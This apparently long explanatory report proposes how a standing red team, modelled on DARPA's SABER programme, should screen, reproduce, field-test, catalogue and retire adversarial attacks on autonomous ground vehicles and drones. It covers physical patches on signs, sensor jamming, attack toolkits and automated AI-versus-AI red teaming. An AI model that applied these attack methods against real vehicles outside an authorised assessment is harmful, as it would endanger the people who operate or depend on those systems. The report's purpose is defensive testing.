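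Bidders also had to discuss expected performance, time and cost, and explain why their approach was better than the alternatives. DARPA told them that computing would count towards the red team's effectiveness score and that research costs would also affect it. Suppose a technique takes 40 staff-days to develop and two to use. The first use takes 42 staff-days in total, but the average over 20 uses is four. A permanent team should record development and use separately, or it will reject techniques that would justify their development time within a year.

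DARPA wanted attacks that work against a variety of systems, and said that provable guarantees may matter less than operational effectiveness. When a bidder asked how it weighed novel and diverse effects against repeatable ones, DARPA called novelty "a heavy focus", though it said repeatability would be important too. Emphasising novelty makes sense for a research programme, but a permanent team should probably favour repeatability, because it can't check a repair with an attack that works only occasionally.

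Public catalogues grade techniques by different kinds of evidence. MITRE ATLAS labels a technique "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it. PR3TACK gives top priority to techniques with working code, middle priority to those supported by technical reasoning, and lowest priority to ideas from academic research or unfinished investigations. An attack with working code that nobody has tried outside a laboratory would get PR3TACK's top priority but only ATLAS's lowest label, "Feasible". A screener should record both whether a technique has working code, which makes it easy to reproduce, and whether a real attacker has used it, which makes it urgent.

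PR3TACK's entry form is also worth borrowing. Contributors use it to describe a technique, assess its feasibility and impact, and suggest defences. A red team for vehicles could add fields for the concept of operation, the access level and the costs, and still keep the form to a page.

### Reproducing the attack indoors

At the next gate, an engineer repeats the attack on a model the team controls. This should not be the engineer who invented the attack, for the same reasons that SABER's government team operates the contractors' tools. DARPA said it might provide a surrogate system to attack but told performers to be ready to use their own, so a team should budget for a copy of the target's sensors and, if possible, a similar model.

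Repeating an attack once on the paper's own model shows only that the published code runs. Trying it on a second model with a different design or training data gives an early indication of whether the attack depends on quirks of the first. If it fails on the second model, the team can still use it against systems similar to the original, but shouldn't expect it to be the general-purpose tool that DARPA wants.

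An engineer can wrongly reject an attack that happens to fail in its first few runs. An attack that works on one run in three will fail five times in a row about 13% of the time, and ten times in a row less than 2% of the time. Extra runs on a computer take few resources, so there is no good reason to reject a candidate after five failures. Outdoor runs are expensive, so engineers are much more tempted to stop early.

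### From the laboratory to the field

Physical attacks can lose the most effectiveness between the laboratory and the field. DARPA told the integrator that attacks should "lose minimal effectiveness" when delivered by a real route, but it published no figures for how much they usually lose. The best evidence comes from attacks on road signs, which are much simpler targets than an off-road vehicle with five kinds of sensor.

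In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov, Fernandes and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a different sign. The attack succeeded in 100% of images in laboratory settings and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. A per-frame success rate is weak evidence of how a whole vehicle will behave. If a vehicle classified ten frames on its approach and the results were independent, the attack would succeed on all ten in only 19% of approaches. Successive frames resemble one another, so the true figure would be higher, but one correct reading might be enough to make the vehicle stop.

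*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie, Sato and colleagues, 2025) found a version of this problem in cars on sale to the public. Some published attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular commercial systems but did not transfer reliably to others, and overall success was much lower than the earlier papers suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. An attack that hides a sign must therefore keep working throughout the car's approach, while one that makes a false sign appear may need to work only briefly. SABER's ground vehicle builds a map from its sensor data, so it may store detections in a similar way.

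A misread sign doesn't necessarily change how a vehicle drives, either. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined whether well-known attacks on stop-sign detection would make a self-driving system break traffic rules. None of the representative attacks did. Their designers had used unrealistic sign sizes and ignored how the vehicle moves and reacts. Correcting both faults raised the rate of violations by around 70%.

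A team that had tested only the original attacks, and not the redesign, would have dropped an idea that could work. A technique that fails in the field should go back to its developer with a record of the stage at which the effect disappeared. The team can find that stage by measuring the effect in order: on digital images, on a printed object seen through the real camera, from a moving vehicle, and on the complete system with its planning software running. If the effect disappears at the camera stage, better materials may restore it. If the model is fooled but the vehicle still drives normally, other sensors or the planner may be compensating, and a better patch probably won't help.

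The field test also needs a control. SABER's first exercise measures how far the red team can reduce a ground vehicle's speed, but an autonomous vehicle may slow down for any unfamiliar object on its route. Operators should therefore repeat some runs with a plain object of the same size and attribute only the extra slowing to the technique. They should also record distance, angle, light and weather on every run, so that if the technique later fails, another team can check whether the conditions were different before concluding that the defenders have fixed the weakness.

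None of the three studies tested a military vehicle, a drone, or an attack on several kinds of sensor at once. They are good evidence that success on images overstates success on vehicles, but they don't show how large the drop would be for other techniques. In the sign studies, the drop ranged from almost nothing to a total loss of success, depending on the system and on what counted as success. A team has to measure the drop for each technique and each type of target.

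### Twenty candidates a quarter

To see how the gates work together, suppose a red team assigns four people to intake, which gives it about 240 staff-days a quarter. It finds 20 candidates each quarter and has 12 techniques in its toolkit. It can use a test range and a vehicle for nine days a quarter. Each field test takes three of those days because the operators need different light and weather.

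| Gate | Candidates arriving | Staff-days each | Staff-days a quarter | Candidates passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | n/a | n/a | 12 | 20 |
| Screen | 20 | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| Reproduce | 8 | 8 | 64 | 5 |
| Field test | 5, of which 3 get a test | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| Admit | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Review and retire | 12 in the toolkit | 1 | 12 | n/a |

The work takes 174 staff-days, which leaves the team 66 to spare, but a queue still forms at the field test. Five candidates arrive each quarter and the range can take only three, so the queue grows by two a quarter and reaches eight after a year. Clearing those eight would take another eight months even if no new candidates arrived, and the developers may well have retrained the target's models by then.

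Hiring a fifth person would not help, and using the spare staff-days to screen and reproduce more candidates would only make the queue grow faster. A better use would be to give each candidate a four-staff-day test between the laboratory and the range, for instance with the real camera on an ordinary vehicle in a car park. Testing all five candidates would take 20 staff-days and leave the team with 46. If two failed, the remaining three would fit the range time and the queue would stop growing.

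SABER faces a similar limit. Each of its two exercises includes 21 days for testing newly developed techniques, split into three one-week experiments. At three days per technique, all the contractors and the government team together could test seven in isolation. The operators can test some techniques side by side or within one kill chain, but then it's harder to tell which technique caused the effect. Public documents don't describe how DARPA intends to divide the time.

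### The attacks a team wrongly turns away

A team that admits a useless technique usually finds out, because the technique fails in an assessment, people complain, and someone reviews it. Until then, the owner of a system that has survived the attack may believe it is safe. The team won't discover that it wrongly rejected a technique until an adversary uses it. If the team judges its intake only by how well admitted techniques perform, it will become steadily stricter, and its figures won't show when it has become too strict.

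Screeners are more likely to wrongly reject a technique when it works only in combination with others. A screener who judged techniques one at a time would have dismissed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, as OpenAI's engineers at first did. A red team can partly guard against this by keeping a list of techniques that failed only because they lacked something, such as access or a way past a second sensor, and rereading it whenever the toolkit gains a technique that might supply what was missing.

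The voting rule at screening also affects how many good candidates are lost. Suppose each of two reviewers would wrongly reject a good candidate 30% of the time, independently of the other. Together they will reject 51% of good candidates if both votes are needed to pass, but only 9% if one is enough. Requiring only one vote will also let more weak candidates through, and each takes eight staff-days to reproduce. One vote is the better rule for a team that has spare staff-days and a low-effort test before the range.

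The team can also check its rejections directly. In the example, screening rejects 12 candidates a quarter. Trying to reproduce two of them, chosen at random, would take 16 staff-days a quarter. The check is worth doing, but the evidence it provides is weak. If all eight candidates checked in a year failed, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 31% of its rejects would have passed the reproduction gate. The team would learn more from a single success, because it could go back to the form and see which criterion had led the reviewers to reject that candidate.

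### When to retire a technique

A toolkit that only grows becomes harder to maintain and slower to search, so the team should review each technique on a fixed date and after every assessment that uses it. It seems reasonable to retire a technique if it has failed against every current target in two successive assessments, with enough runs to rule out bad luck; if another technique achieves the same effect faster or with fewer resources; if the sensor or type of model it attacks has gone out of service; or if it needs access that no plausible adversary could get. No public SABER document contains such rules, and the threshold of two assessments is a judgement that a team should revise as it gains experience.

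When a technique stops working after a repair, the team still needs it for regression tests, which repeat an earlier successful attack to check that the repair still holds. The next round of retraining may also bring the weakness back. The team should therefore retire a technique by leaving it out of new kill chains but keeping its files, materials list and test record.

MITRE ATT&CK offers a precedent for keeping retired attacks. Its editors mark old entries as deprecated, and its *Version History* links to preserved copies of earlier editions. In October 2026 they restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). ATT&CK publishes two editions a year, so the technique had been out of the catalogue for about four years. If the editors had deleted the entry, they would have had to rewrite it from scratch.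 A red team that deleted its record of a physical attack would lose much more, because it would also have to repeat the field tests.

The team should record why it retired each technique and what would justify using it again, such as a new camera on the vehicle or an easier way to get the model's weights. It should also give each technique its own permanent ID, because public catalogues keep changing their labels. NIST renamed its "abuse" class of attacks "misuse" in 2025, and ATLAS renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" category in two, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for that month refers users to guidance on migrating their records. A team that files its attacks only under public labels will eventually fail to find an old technique and develop it again.

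## Building a toolkit that accepts new tools

Once a technique has passed intake, the red team must be able to use it with its other tools. In SABER this is the integrator's job, and the tools have very little in common. A printed patch has to be carried to a chosen spot, a cyber tool runs on a network, and a radio emitter must sit near a sensor and can't be switched on without permission. DARPA therefore looked for an integrator that could combine systems not designed to work together.

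### One framework for unlike tools

DARPA's solicitation requires the framework to accept attack effects that the government team devises, and to use knowledge of the environment and the target when generating attacks. The red team may know little about the component it is attacking, so the framework also has to use new information as it arrives. These requirements limit the possible designs, though the public documents don't prescribe one.

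The framework can accommodate very different tools if it describes each one by what must be true before the team can use it and what will be true afterwards. A cyber tool might require a foothold on the network where the developers store their model, and give the team a copy of the weights. Patch-design software requires those weights or a substitute model, plus the camera's properties, and produces a file for the printer. An emitter must be within range of a sensor, and alters the sensor's data for as long as it runs. Planning software can then assemble a kill chain by matching the result of one tool to the requirements of the next. The chain must include the steps that gain access, because DARPA told bidders that the red team must obtain access as well as apply the effect.

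This matching saves field time. A team with 12 tools could form 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered sequences of three. In most of these, one tool doesn't help the next, and software can discard them before outdoor testing begins.

The framework also needs a description of the target, which will start almost empty. Suppose a team begins a seven-day experiment knowing only that the vehicle has a camera and lidar, so it designs its first patch on a substitute model. On the third day, the team obtains the real weights through a cyber intrusion and adds them to the target description, and the framework flags the patch for redesign. If printing takes two days, the better patch will arrive with time for only a few runs, and the team should see that delay before it decides whether to redesign. Each fact about the target also needs a date and a source, because it may no longer be true if the developers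 retrain the model.

Adding the government team's own ideas is harder, because operators will often notice an effect before anyone has a tool for producing it. They might see the vehicle slow down whenever dust blows in front of its lidar. The framework should let them enter "false obstacle in the lidar data" as an effect, then search for tools that could cause it. To do this, it must store effects separately from tools. Otherwise, the team could enter only attacks it already knew how to carry out.

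Every step goes into one log, whether a program or a person performed it. A cyber tool can record its own start time, but a person laying a patch on the ground has to press a button to record the time. The clocks must agree closely, because a vehicle moving at five metres a second covers 15 metres in three seconds, so a three-second error could attribute a slowdown to the wrong object. Many field clocks take their time from satellite navigation signals, and these clocks would be a poor choice when the red team is jamming those signals.

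### What to record about each tool

The planner can only be as good as the information it has about each tool. The table shows a complete record for a hypothetical printed patch.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Input | A copied or substitute model, the printer's colour range and the expected viewing angles |
| Access level required | Grey-box; white-box improves the design |
| Target component | The model that classifies terrain from camera images |
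| Expected effect | Average speed fell from 5.0 to 3.5 metres a second over 20 dry daytime runs; no effect in rain |
| Time | Two days to design and print; ten minutes to place |
| Cost | $900 for materials and computing; three staff-days |
| Safety limits | Closed course only, with someone ready to stop the vehicle |
| Version | Design software 2.3, print batch 7, tested against the vehicle's May model |
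| Proof test | A fresh print fools the stored reference model in at least 34 of 50 photographs |

The entry for time separates preparation from delivery because DARPA's documents differ on whether delivery counts. The solicitation's effectiveness score includes the time and cost "to generate and deliver" an effect, while DARPA's slides include only generating it. A team that records both can calculate either version later. SABER would also need a field for classification, since some of the research is unclassified but the exercises are classified.

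Safety limits vary most from tool to tool. They would include the permitted frequencies, power and hours for an emitter, and the networks it may touch and the way to stop it for a cyber tool. If the planning software can read these limits, it can reject any planned step that would break one, so operators don't have to remember them all.

The proof test needs the most thought. *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, NVIDIA's documentation for a program that probes language models for weaknesses, describes a useful approach. Developers who write a new probe can run it against a dummy model that always returns empty text, with a dummy detector that passes every answer. If the run finishes, the probe fits the framework. This doesn't test whether the probe can find a weakness, so a vehicle team needs a second test to check the tool's effect.

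For the imaginary patch, an engineer photographs a fresh print 50 times, in varied positions, and feeds the pictures to a stored model. Suppose earlier prints fooled that model 80% of the time. If the new print is just as good and the photographs are independent, there is only about a 1.4% chance that it will fool the model in fewer than 34 of them, so a score that low probably means something is wrong with the ink, the printer or the software. Better defences can't be the cause, because the team never updates the stored model. The team should repeat the test after each software update and also on a schedule, because prints fade and batteries weaken in storage.

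### Six open toolkits

No public toolkit is known to do all of this. DARPA's slides used pictures from two open tools, Counterfit and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), to illustrate the lack of adequate tools, so the agency evidently knew of both and thought they fell short. An integrator could still borrow a lot from these two and four others.

ART is a library of attacks and defences, used mainly on models that classify or detect. It had more than 55 attacks in March 2026, according to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*. Armory came out of GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), an earlier DARPA programme on defending AI, and ran attacks against defences in repeatable scenarios. It relied heavily on ART for its attacks and used data from MITRE (DARPA, 2021). Armory's developers wrote every attack and defence to ART's standard pattern so that users could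 swap one for another, according to the project's description, *armory*.

Of the six, Counterfit is the closest to an integrator's work. Microsoft's *Counterfit* describes the tool as a layer that brings several attack libraries under one set of commands. Each target accepts images, text or tables, and the user can run only attacks that work on that kind of data. SABER needs a more complex version of this matching, since a vehicle attack might have ten conditions instead of one. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks code repositories, listed 24 unresolved issues for Counterfit in March 2025.

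The other three toolkits test generative AI. Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) keeps attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers in separate registries, according to *PyRIT*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake. A converter changes the form of an input, and a scorer judges the response. PyRIT's developers have already brought in some techniques from garak, which is good evidence that a registry makes borrowing practical. Inspect, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides the software for running tests and leaves much of their content to the user. According to the institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), other people can supply extensions as separate packages. This would suit a red team with several contractors, since each could maintain its own tool without changing the shared code.

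A CSET survey of 23 tools placed garak and Inspect at opposite ends of a range. A team can run garak almost immediately but is limited to the kinds of attack its developers anticipated, while a team using Inspect must write code and supply its own test data. The contrast has since weakened. In May 2026, Cankurt reported in *Garak* that version 0.15.0 of the tool had added a probe that attacks over several turns of conversation and another for the tools that AI agents use.

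| Toolkit | What it tests | Design | Latest known release or code change | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Mainly discriminative AI | Library of attacks and defences | Version 1.20.1, July 2025 | Cankurt |
| Armory | Mainly discriminative AI | Testbed with repeatable scenarios | Successor library changed in July 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |
| Counterfit | Mainly discriminative AI | One set of commands over several libraries | Code changed in October 2023 | Ecosyste.ms |
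| PyRIT | Generative AI | Registries of interchangeable parts | Version 1.1.0, September 2026 | Rubinlake |
| garak | Language models | Scanner with plug-ins | Version 0.15.0, by May 2026 | Cankurt |
| Inspect | Language models | Framework for tests the user supplies | Version 0.3.271, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |

In all six, a computer delivers the attack. An integrator for SABER would have to add everything concerning people, places, weather and physical safety.

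### What happens when a toolkit loses its owner

Development has slowed or stopped on the toolkits that best suit a vehicle red team, probably because attention has moved to generative AI, as it has in the public catalogues. ART is the most active of the three. Its code changed in December 2025 (Good First Issue, *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*), but version 1.20.1 was still the latest release listed in June 2026 (Release Alert, *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*). A smaller toolkit for the same kind of model, Intel Labs' *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit*, closed in July 2026, according to its notice, which advises anyone who still needs the code to make their own copy.

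Microsoft stopped maintaining Counterfit because its priorities changed. Microsoft (2024) explained that it built PyRIT because, with generative AI, "the underlying principles and the threat surface had changed". It said Counterfit still had value for older kinds of machine learning, but the last known change to the code was already four months old. Counterfit's installation instructions still use Python 3.8, which has had no official fixes since October 2024.

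Armory is the more worrying case for SABER, because DARPA paid for it. In 2021 the agency hoped that GARD would turn ART into a definitive standard, with Armory as the place to test defences. As the programme wound down, the developers restricted the original Armory to GARD's own researchers and sent everyone else to a new library. Two Six Labs announced in *Armory-library* that the original would be archived in 2024 and not developed further. The new library had 18 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest, when Ecosyste.ms checked it in 2025, compared with 183 for the original. DARPA calls a scalable toolkit a key output of SABER, and the last two months of the schedule are for packaging what the contractors have made. Unless an organisation has agreed by then to own the toolkit and pay for its upkeep, its development could end, as the original Armory's did.

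A red team that depends on outside toolkits can make them easier to replace by connecting its tools to them through a thin layer of its own code. Replacing a toolkit then means changing only that layer, instead of rewriting the connection for each of the team's 12 tools. The team should also keep its tool records in plain files that people can read without the toolkit.

It is also useful to keep a working copy of each old version, because updates sometimes remove attacks. When ART's developers dropped support for two ageing machine-learning frameworks in version 1.20.0, they also removed the attacks that existed only for those frameworks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. A team that had used one of those attacks and kept no old copy could no longer use it to check whether an old weakness had returned.

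Old copies also carry a risk because they don't receive security fixes. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in one component of ART, up to version 1.20.1, that lets a malicious model file run an attacker's code on the computer that loads it. A red team is unusually exposed to this kind of flaw because it regularly loads models taken from other people's systems. It should keep its old versions on an isolated machine.

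Toolkits that change quickly cause the opposite problem. The UK AI Security Institute published ten releases of Inspect in September 2026, and no small team could repeat every proof test ten times a month. PyRIT's developers rewrote large parts of it for version 0.10.0 and, according to Microsoft's *Releases*, promised to phase out old features more gradually from then on. A team could reasonably update once a quarter, after all its proof tests have passed, with exceptions only for urgent security fixes.

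### An agent that recommends techniques

DARPA's slides describe a more ambitious goal, in which a software agent receives information about the target's AI pipeline and recommends techniques and tools. The red team tries them, and the results go back to the agent and to the researchers who develop new techniques. The slides contrast this with selecting attacks at random, but no experienced operator does that. A fairer comparison would be with a good operator who has read the same description of the target.

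The public documents don't explain how the agent would choose. Much of its work would be simple filtering to remove tools that need access the team lacks, attack a sensor the vehicle doesn't carry, or break a safety limit. Choosing among the remaining tools is harder, because the agent has to compare some that the team has used often with others that it has barely used.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. With each pull, the gambler learns about one machine but spends money that could have gone into another. A red team faces the same tradeoff with each outdoor run. Suppose three techniques pass the filter, all equally damaging and equally expensive. The agent adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each technique's record before estimating its success rate, so an untried technique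 starts at 50%.

| Technique | Past runs | Successes | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | 20 | 12 | 13 ÷ 22 = 59% |
| Sensor disturbance | 5 | 2 | 3 ÷ 7 = 43% |
| New projection method | 0 | 0 | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |

An agent that always recommends the attack with the highest estimate will choose the patch. If the patch works 60% of the time, further runs will keep its estimate near that figure. The chance that bad luck ever pushes the estimate below 50% is only about 13%, however long the team continues. The projection method might work 75% of the time, but the agent would probably never find out, because it collects evidence only about the attacks it recommends.

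Reserving some runs for untried techniques breaks this loop. Suppose the team has 24 runs and gives six of them to the projection method. It then uses the other 18 for whichever technique has the higher estimate. Four successes in the six runs would raise the projection method's estimate to 5 ÷ 8, or 63%, which is higher than the patch's.

| True success rate of the projection method | Chance that it overtakes the patch | Expected successes with the reserve | Expected successes with the patch alone |
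|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 83% | 17.5 | 14.4 |
| 30% | 7% | 12.2 | 14.4 |

The reserve adds about three successes if the new technique is good and loses about two if it is poor. Within these 24 runs, it is worthwhile only if at least 41% of new techniques are as good as the one in the first row. Over 96 runs, the threshold falls to 23% because the team has longer to use what it learned. A team that expects to attack the same kind of vehicle for years should therefore reserve more than a team with one exercise left. SABER falls between these two cases, since it moves from ground vehicles to drones after nine months.

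A well-known but more elaborate rule, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each technique's observed success rate. The bonus is the square root of (2 ln N) ÷ n, where N is the number of runs so far and n is the number with that technique. Once the agent had tried the projector once, the patch would score 0.60 + 0.57 = 1.17 and the sensor disturbance 0.40 + 1.14 = 1.54. The rule works well over thousands of inexpensive trials. With 24 outdoor runs, it would send the team back to a technique that has failed three times out of five, mostly because that technique has had only five runs. A fixed reserve is cruder, but the head of the team can see exactly how much range time it will use.

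A real agent would have further reasons to favour familiar attacks. DARPA's effectiveness score counts time and cost, and operators are slow with a tool they have never used. New tools also have sparse records, so the filter may reject one just because a field is blank. The reserve should therefore apply before the score, and a person should review what the filter removed.

The estimates also become outdated, because each retraining of the target changes the odds that an attack succeeds. One remedy is to halve the weight of all earlier runs at each retraining. After three retrainings, the patch's 20 runs would count as two and a half, and its estimate would fall to 56%. A few good results from a newer technique would then displace the patch.

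A more basic objection is that the agent's goal should depend on what the red team wants to learn. If the team wants to know how much harm a competent enemy could do, it should use its best attack, and the rule above serves that purpose. But fooling the same camera for the thirteenth time does little to help it find weaknesses. For that, the team could give the agent full credit for the first success against a component and very little for later ones, which would push it towards new attacks even without a reserve. DARPA's score rewards damage, speed and low cost but not discovery, so an agent trained to maximise it would tend to repeat the same attacks. A permanent team probably needs both kinds of recommendation, and should keep their results separate.

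### Automated and human red teaming

The recommending agent would leave the attacks to people. Some toolkits for language models go further and use one AI system to attack another, with a third to judge the result. In an announcement promoting its automated red-teaming agent, Microsoft (2025) argued that human red teaming takes so much time and resources that it can delay AI adoption. Microsoft had been more cautious in its 2024 post, where it wrote that automation was necessary for scale but "not a replacement for manual probing". Its own red team used automation for routine tasks and to identify risky areas that deserved a closer look.

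CSET's survey also suggests that automation is faster, but it raises doubts about quality. More than half of the testing tools it examined used AI to score the results, which is much faster than human scoring. None explicitly provided for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. An automated campaign can therefore produce thousands of results that nobody has checked. CSET also judged that generative AI lacks the creativity red teaming needs, but models have improved quickly since then, so that judgement needs testing again.

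These are opinions and design observations. Few measurements compare people and automated systems attacking the same target with the same resources, and none is publicly known for a military vehicle or drone. Some of the arguments also apply less well to vehicles and drones than others. SABER's first exercise avoids most of the problems with AI judges because an instrument measures the vehicle's speed. Automation's speed advantage is also smaller, because a computer can try thousands of attacks in simulation or on recorded sensor data, but somebody still has to test the promising ones outdoors. Where range time is already short, automation will help mainly by rejecting weak candidates sooner.

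A red team could make the comparison itself during the indoor stage, giving both sides the same model and the same number of staff-days, including time spent checking automated results. Suppose the human testers find 12 confirmed weaknesses and the automated system finds 18, with six in common, for a total of 24. The automated system has better coverage and takes fewer staff-days per finding, but a team that dropped its human testers would have missed six of the weaknesses.

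The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both sides missed. The automated system found six of the 12 weaknesses the humans found. If it finds half of all weaknesses, its 18 findings imply a total of about 36, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both sides tend to find the easy weaknesses first, which makes the overlap larger than chance would.

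## Planning and running repeated assessments

When a red team attacks a real vehicle, the assessment has to show how far the attack changed the vehicle's behaviour. The team therefore needs to know how the vehicle drives without interference, exactly what the attackers did, and under what conditions. Most of this depends on decisions people make before the vehicle reaches the range.

### One assessment from start to finish

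The system's owner and the red team begin by agreeing which adversary to imitate. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a briefing on Pentagon cyber testing, shows how an Air Force test squadron would do this for an imaginary system that dispatches emergency vehicles. The squadron scores each route into the system from 1 to 5 for how feasible an attack would be, and again for how capable the likely adversary is. The vehicles' internal data network gets a 4 and a 5. The USB ports get a 1 for feasibility because the owner has disabled them and filled them with epoxy, and a 4 for capability because the adversary is good at attacks through portable media.

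An AI red team could score the cameras, the lidar and the training data store in the same way, and spend most of its range time on routes with two high scores. It should still try a low-scoring route occasionally, because the vehicle it tests may be missing an expected protection, such as glued ports. The Pentagon's current manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Department of War, 2026), similarly states that risk assessments should inform future testing without limiting it.

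The two sides then write down the limits. The manual requires a readiness review to examine the rules of engagement, including a list of approved targets and a "do not strike" list. The test plan must also define how freely the testers may move through the system and adapt to what they find. To avoid biasing the results, the plan can't leave out a component because it has known weaknesses, and the testers can't change the plan because they know a component will fail. Without these rules, an owner could, for example, withdraw a camera that the red team fooled in the previous assessment.

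The table below is a suggested plan for a seven-day assessment of a ground vehicle. It assumes that each run takes 30 minutes, including time to reset the course, and that the team drives for eight hours a day.

| When | Work | What the team should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before | Agree the adversary, the limits and the conditions | Signed rules of engagement and a list of runs |
| Day 1 | Check containment, look for earlier intrusions and set the clocks | A clean copy of the software, data and model |
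| Day 2 | Drive eight runs without attacks, then begin attacking | Baseline speeds by day and by night |
| Days 3 to 6 | Attack, with three unattacked runs mixed in each day | A log of every run, including failures |
| Day 7 | Remove all attack equipment, restore the system and debrief | A joint timeline and a list of open questions |

The search for earlier intrusions comes from the manual, which calls it "compromise hunting". If someone else has already tampered with the training data, the baseline will be wrong and the red team may attribute that damage to its own attacks. The unattacked runs continue through the week because the vehicle and the weather change. For example, mud on the lidar could make the vehicle drive more slowly on day 5 even without an attack.

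During the attack, the team has to record what happened as well as what it planned. The Department of War requires testers to note every departure from the plan, along with the new conditions and the reason. Their report must also describe the system as they tested it, including software versions and any differences from the expected configuration. For an AI system, the record should identify the exact model file, since a retrained model may behave differently under the same name.

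At the debrief, the operators should say which runs they think the red team attacked before they see the log. Their guesses are useful evidence of how noticeable each attack was, and they can't be collected once the operators have seen the log. The two teams can then compare records, matching the time the red team switched on an emitter to what the blue team's data shows the vehicle perceived a second later.

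The red team should run the next assessment after a change that could alter the result. The manual lists many such changes, including a software release, a new component, a new attack technique and a different mission. Retraining a perception model isn't on the list but belongs there, because it changes what the vehicle perceives.

### The six phases that SABER wants to match

DARPA used a six-phase process from a Department of Defense (2020) guidebook as its model. The table lists each phase alongside the state of AI testing, as DARPA's slides described it.

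| Phase | What testers do | AI equivalent in March 2025, according to DARPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Establish what the system must withstand | Concepts only |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | Find the routes by which an attacker could reach the system | Concepts only |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Look for weaknesses together with the developers | Isolated efforts |
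| 4. Adversarial developmental test | Attack the system while it is still in development | None |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Examine the system with its owner's help, in realistic use | None |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Play a real adversary against the system and its users | None |

SABER's exercises most resemble the sixth phase. In cybersecurity, testers have usually completed the cooperative fifth phase by then, so they don't spend adversarial time discovering things the owner could have told them. SABER has no separate cooperative phase, but its white-box trials may serve part of the same purpose, because a team that knows the model can find weaknesses quickly and then check which ones an outsider could also exploit.

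The Pentagon has since dropped the six phases. The Department of Defense (2023) was already working on a replacement in June 2023, with a chart showing how the phases corresponded to a future process of repeated tests. A third version of the guidebook came out in June 2025, three months after DARPA's slides, and a slide in Standard's briefing that July reads "No more six phases". The new manual took effect on 25 February 2026, the same month as the first known SABER contracts. Under it, testers plan, prepare, execute, evaluate and report in a loop, and developers fix what they can before the next test.

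For SABER, much of the process stays the same. It still includes requirements, attack surfaces, and cooperative and adversarial tests, but no longer in a fixed order. The main difference is that testing now continues in service whenever the system or the threat changes. Under the earlier process, people could regard testing as finished once a system passed its adversarial assessment and entered service. The manual's approach fits DARPA's original "evergreen" aim better than the process DARPA chose to copy. However, the manual covers developmental testing and doesn't replace the operational testing that SABER is about, so an AI red team will have to fit into both.

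Official guidance on AI has also grown since DARPA drew its table, though it is still thin in places. The manual's entry on AI lists poisoned training data and model parameters, altered analytics and attempts to extract the model as things for testers to consider, but gives no test procedures. Standard announced an online appendix to the guidebook on AI-enabled systems for August 2025. A web page for the Department of War's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* lists a separate guidebook on developmental testing of such systems. DARPA's claim that the later AI phases don't exist is therefore becoming harder to defend for guidance, though there may still be no teams that can carry out the tests.

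### SABER's eight experiments

SABER runs its version of the cycle eight times, four in a nine-month series on an autonomous ground vehicle and then four in a nine-month series on a rotary-wing drone. DARPA scheduled the experiments for months one, three, six and nine of each series and told bidders that each experiment would last at least seven days. The dates below are calculated from 1 February 2026, when the first known contracts began. DARPA has not published these dates.

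| System | Experiment | Programme month | Date by arithmetic | Red team's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 1 | 5 | June 2026 | Existing tools only |
| Ground vehicle | 2 | 7 | August 2026 | SABER's new tools |
| Ground vehicle | 3 | 10 | November 2026 | SABER's new tools |
| Ground vehicle | 4 | 13 | February 2027 | SABER's new tools |
| Drone | 1 | 14 | March 2027 | Existing tools only |
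| Drone | 2 | 16 | May 2027 | SABER's new tools |
| Drone | 3 | 19 | August 2027 | SABER's new tools |
| Drone | 4 | 22 | November 2027 | SABER's new tools |

According to DARPA's slides, each experiment falls at the end of its month. Lockheed Martin's contract ends on 31 January 2028, exactly 24 months after a 1 February 2026 start, which supports the calculation. If DARPA instead counted from May, when Kitware announced its contract, the whole schedule would shift three months later, putting the first experiment in September 2026.

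By the February count, two experiments should already have taken place, but no public report describes either of them. DARPA has not named the vehicle either. It may come from RACER, the off-road driving programme that a bidder asked about. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reported in January that RACER was about to finish, after a last set of tests in late 2025. Its vehicles are still running, though. *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish news report by OKDiario based on an Army article, says that four of them searched for targets as a team in Kentucky on 15 October 2026 and that another trial will follow in December. Neither report mentions SABER.

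The choice of vehicle affects which attacks are worth preparing. Daigle reported that RACER's software can drive a vehicle off-road without satellite navigation or a map of the route. A red team that had spent two months preparing to jam satellite signals might achieve very little against such a vehicle.

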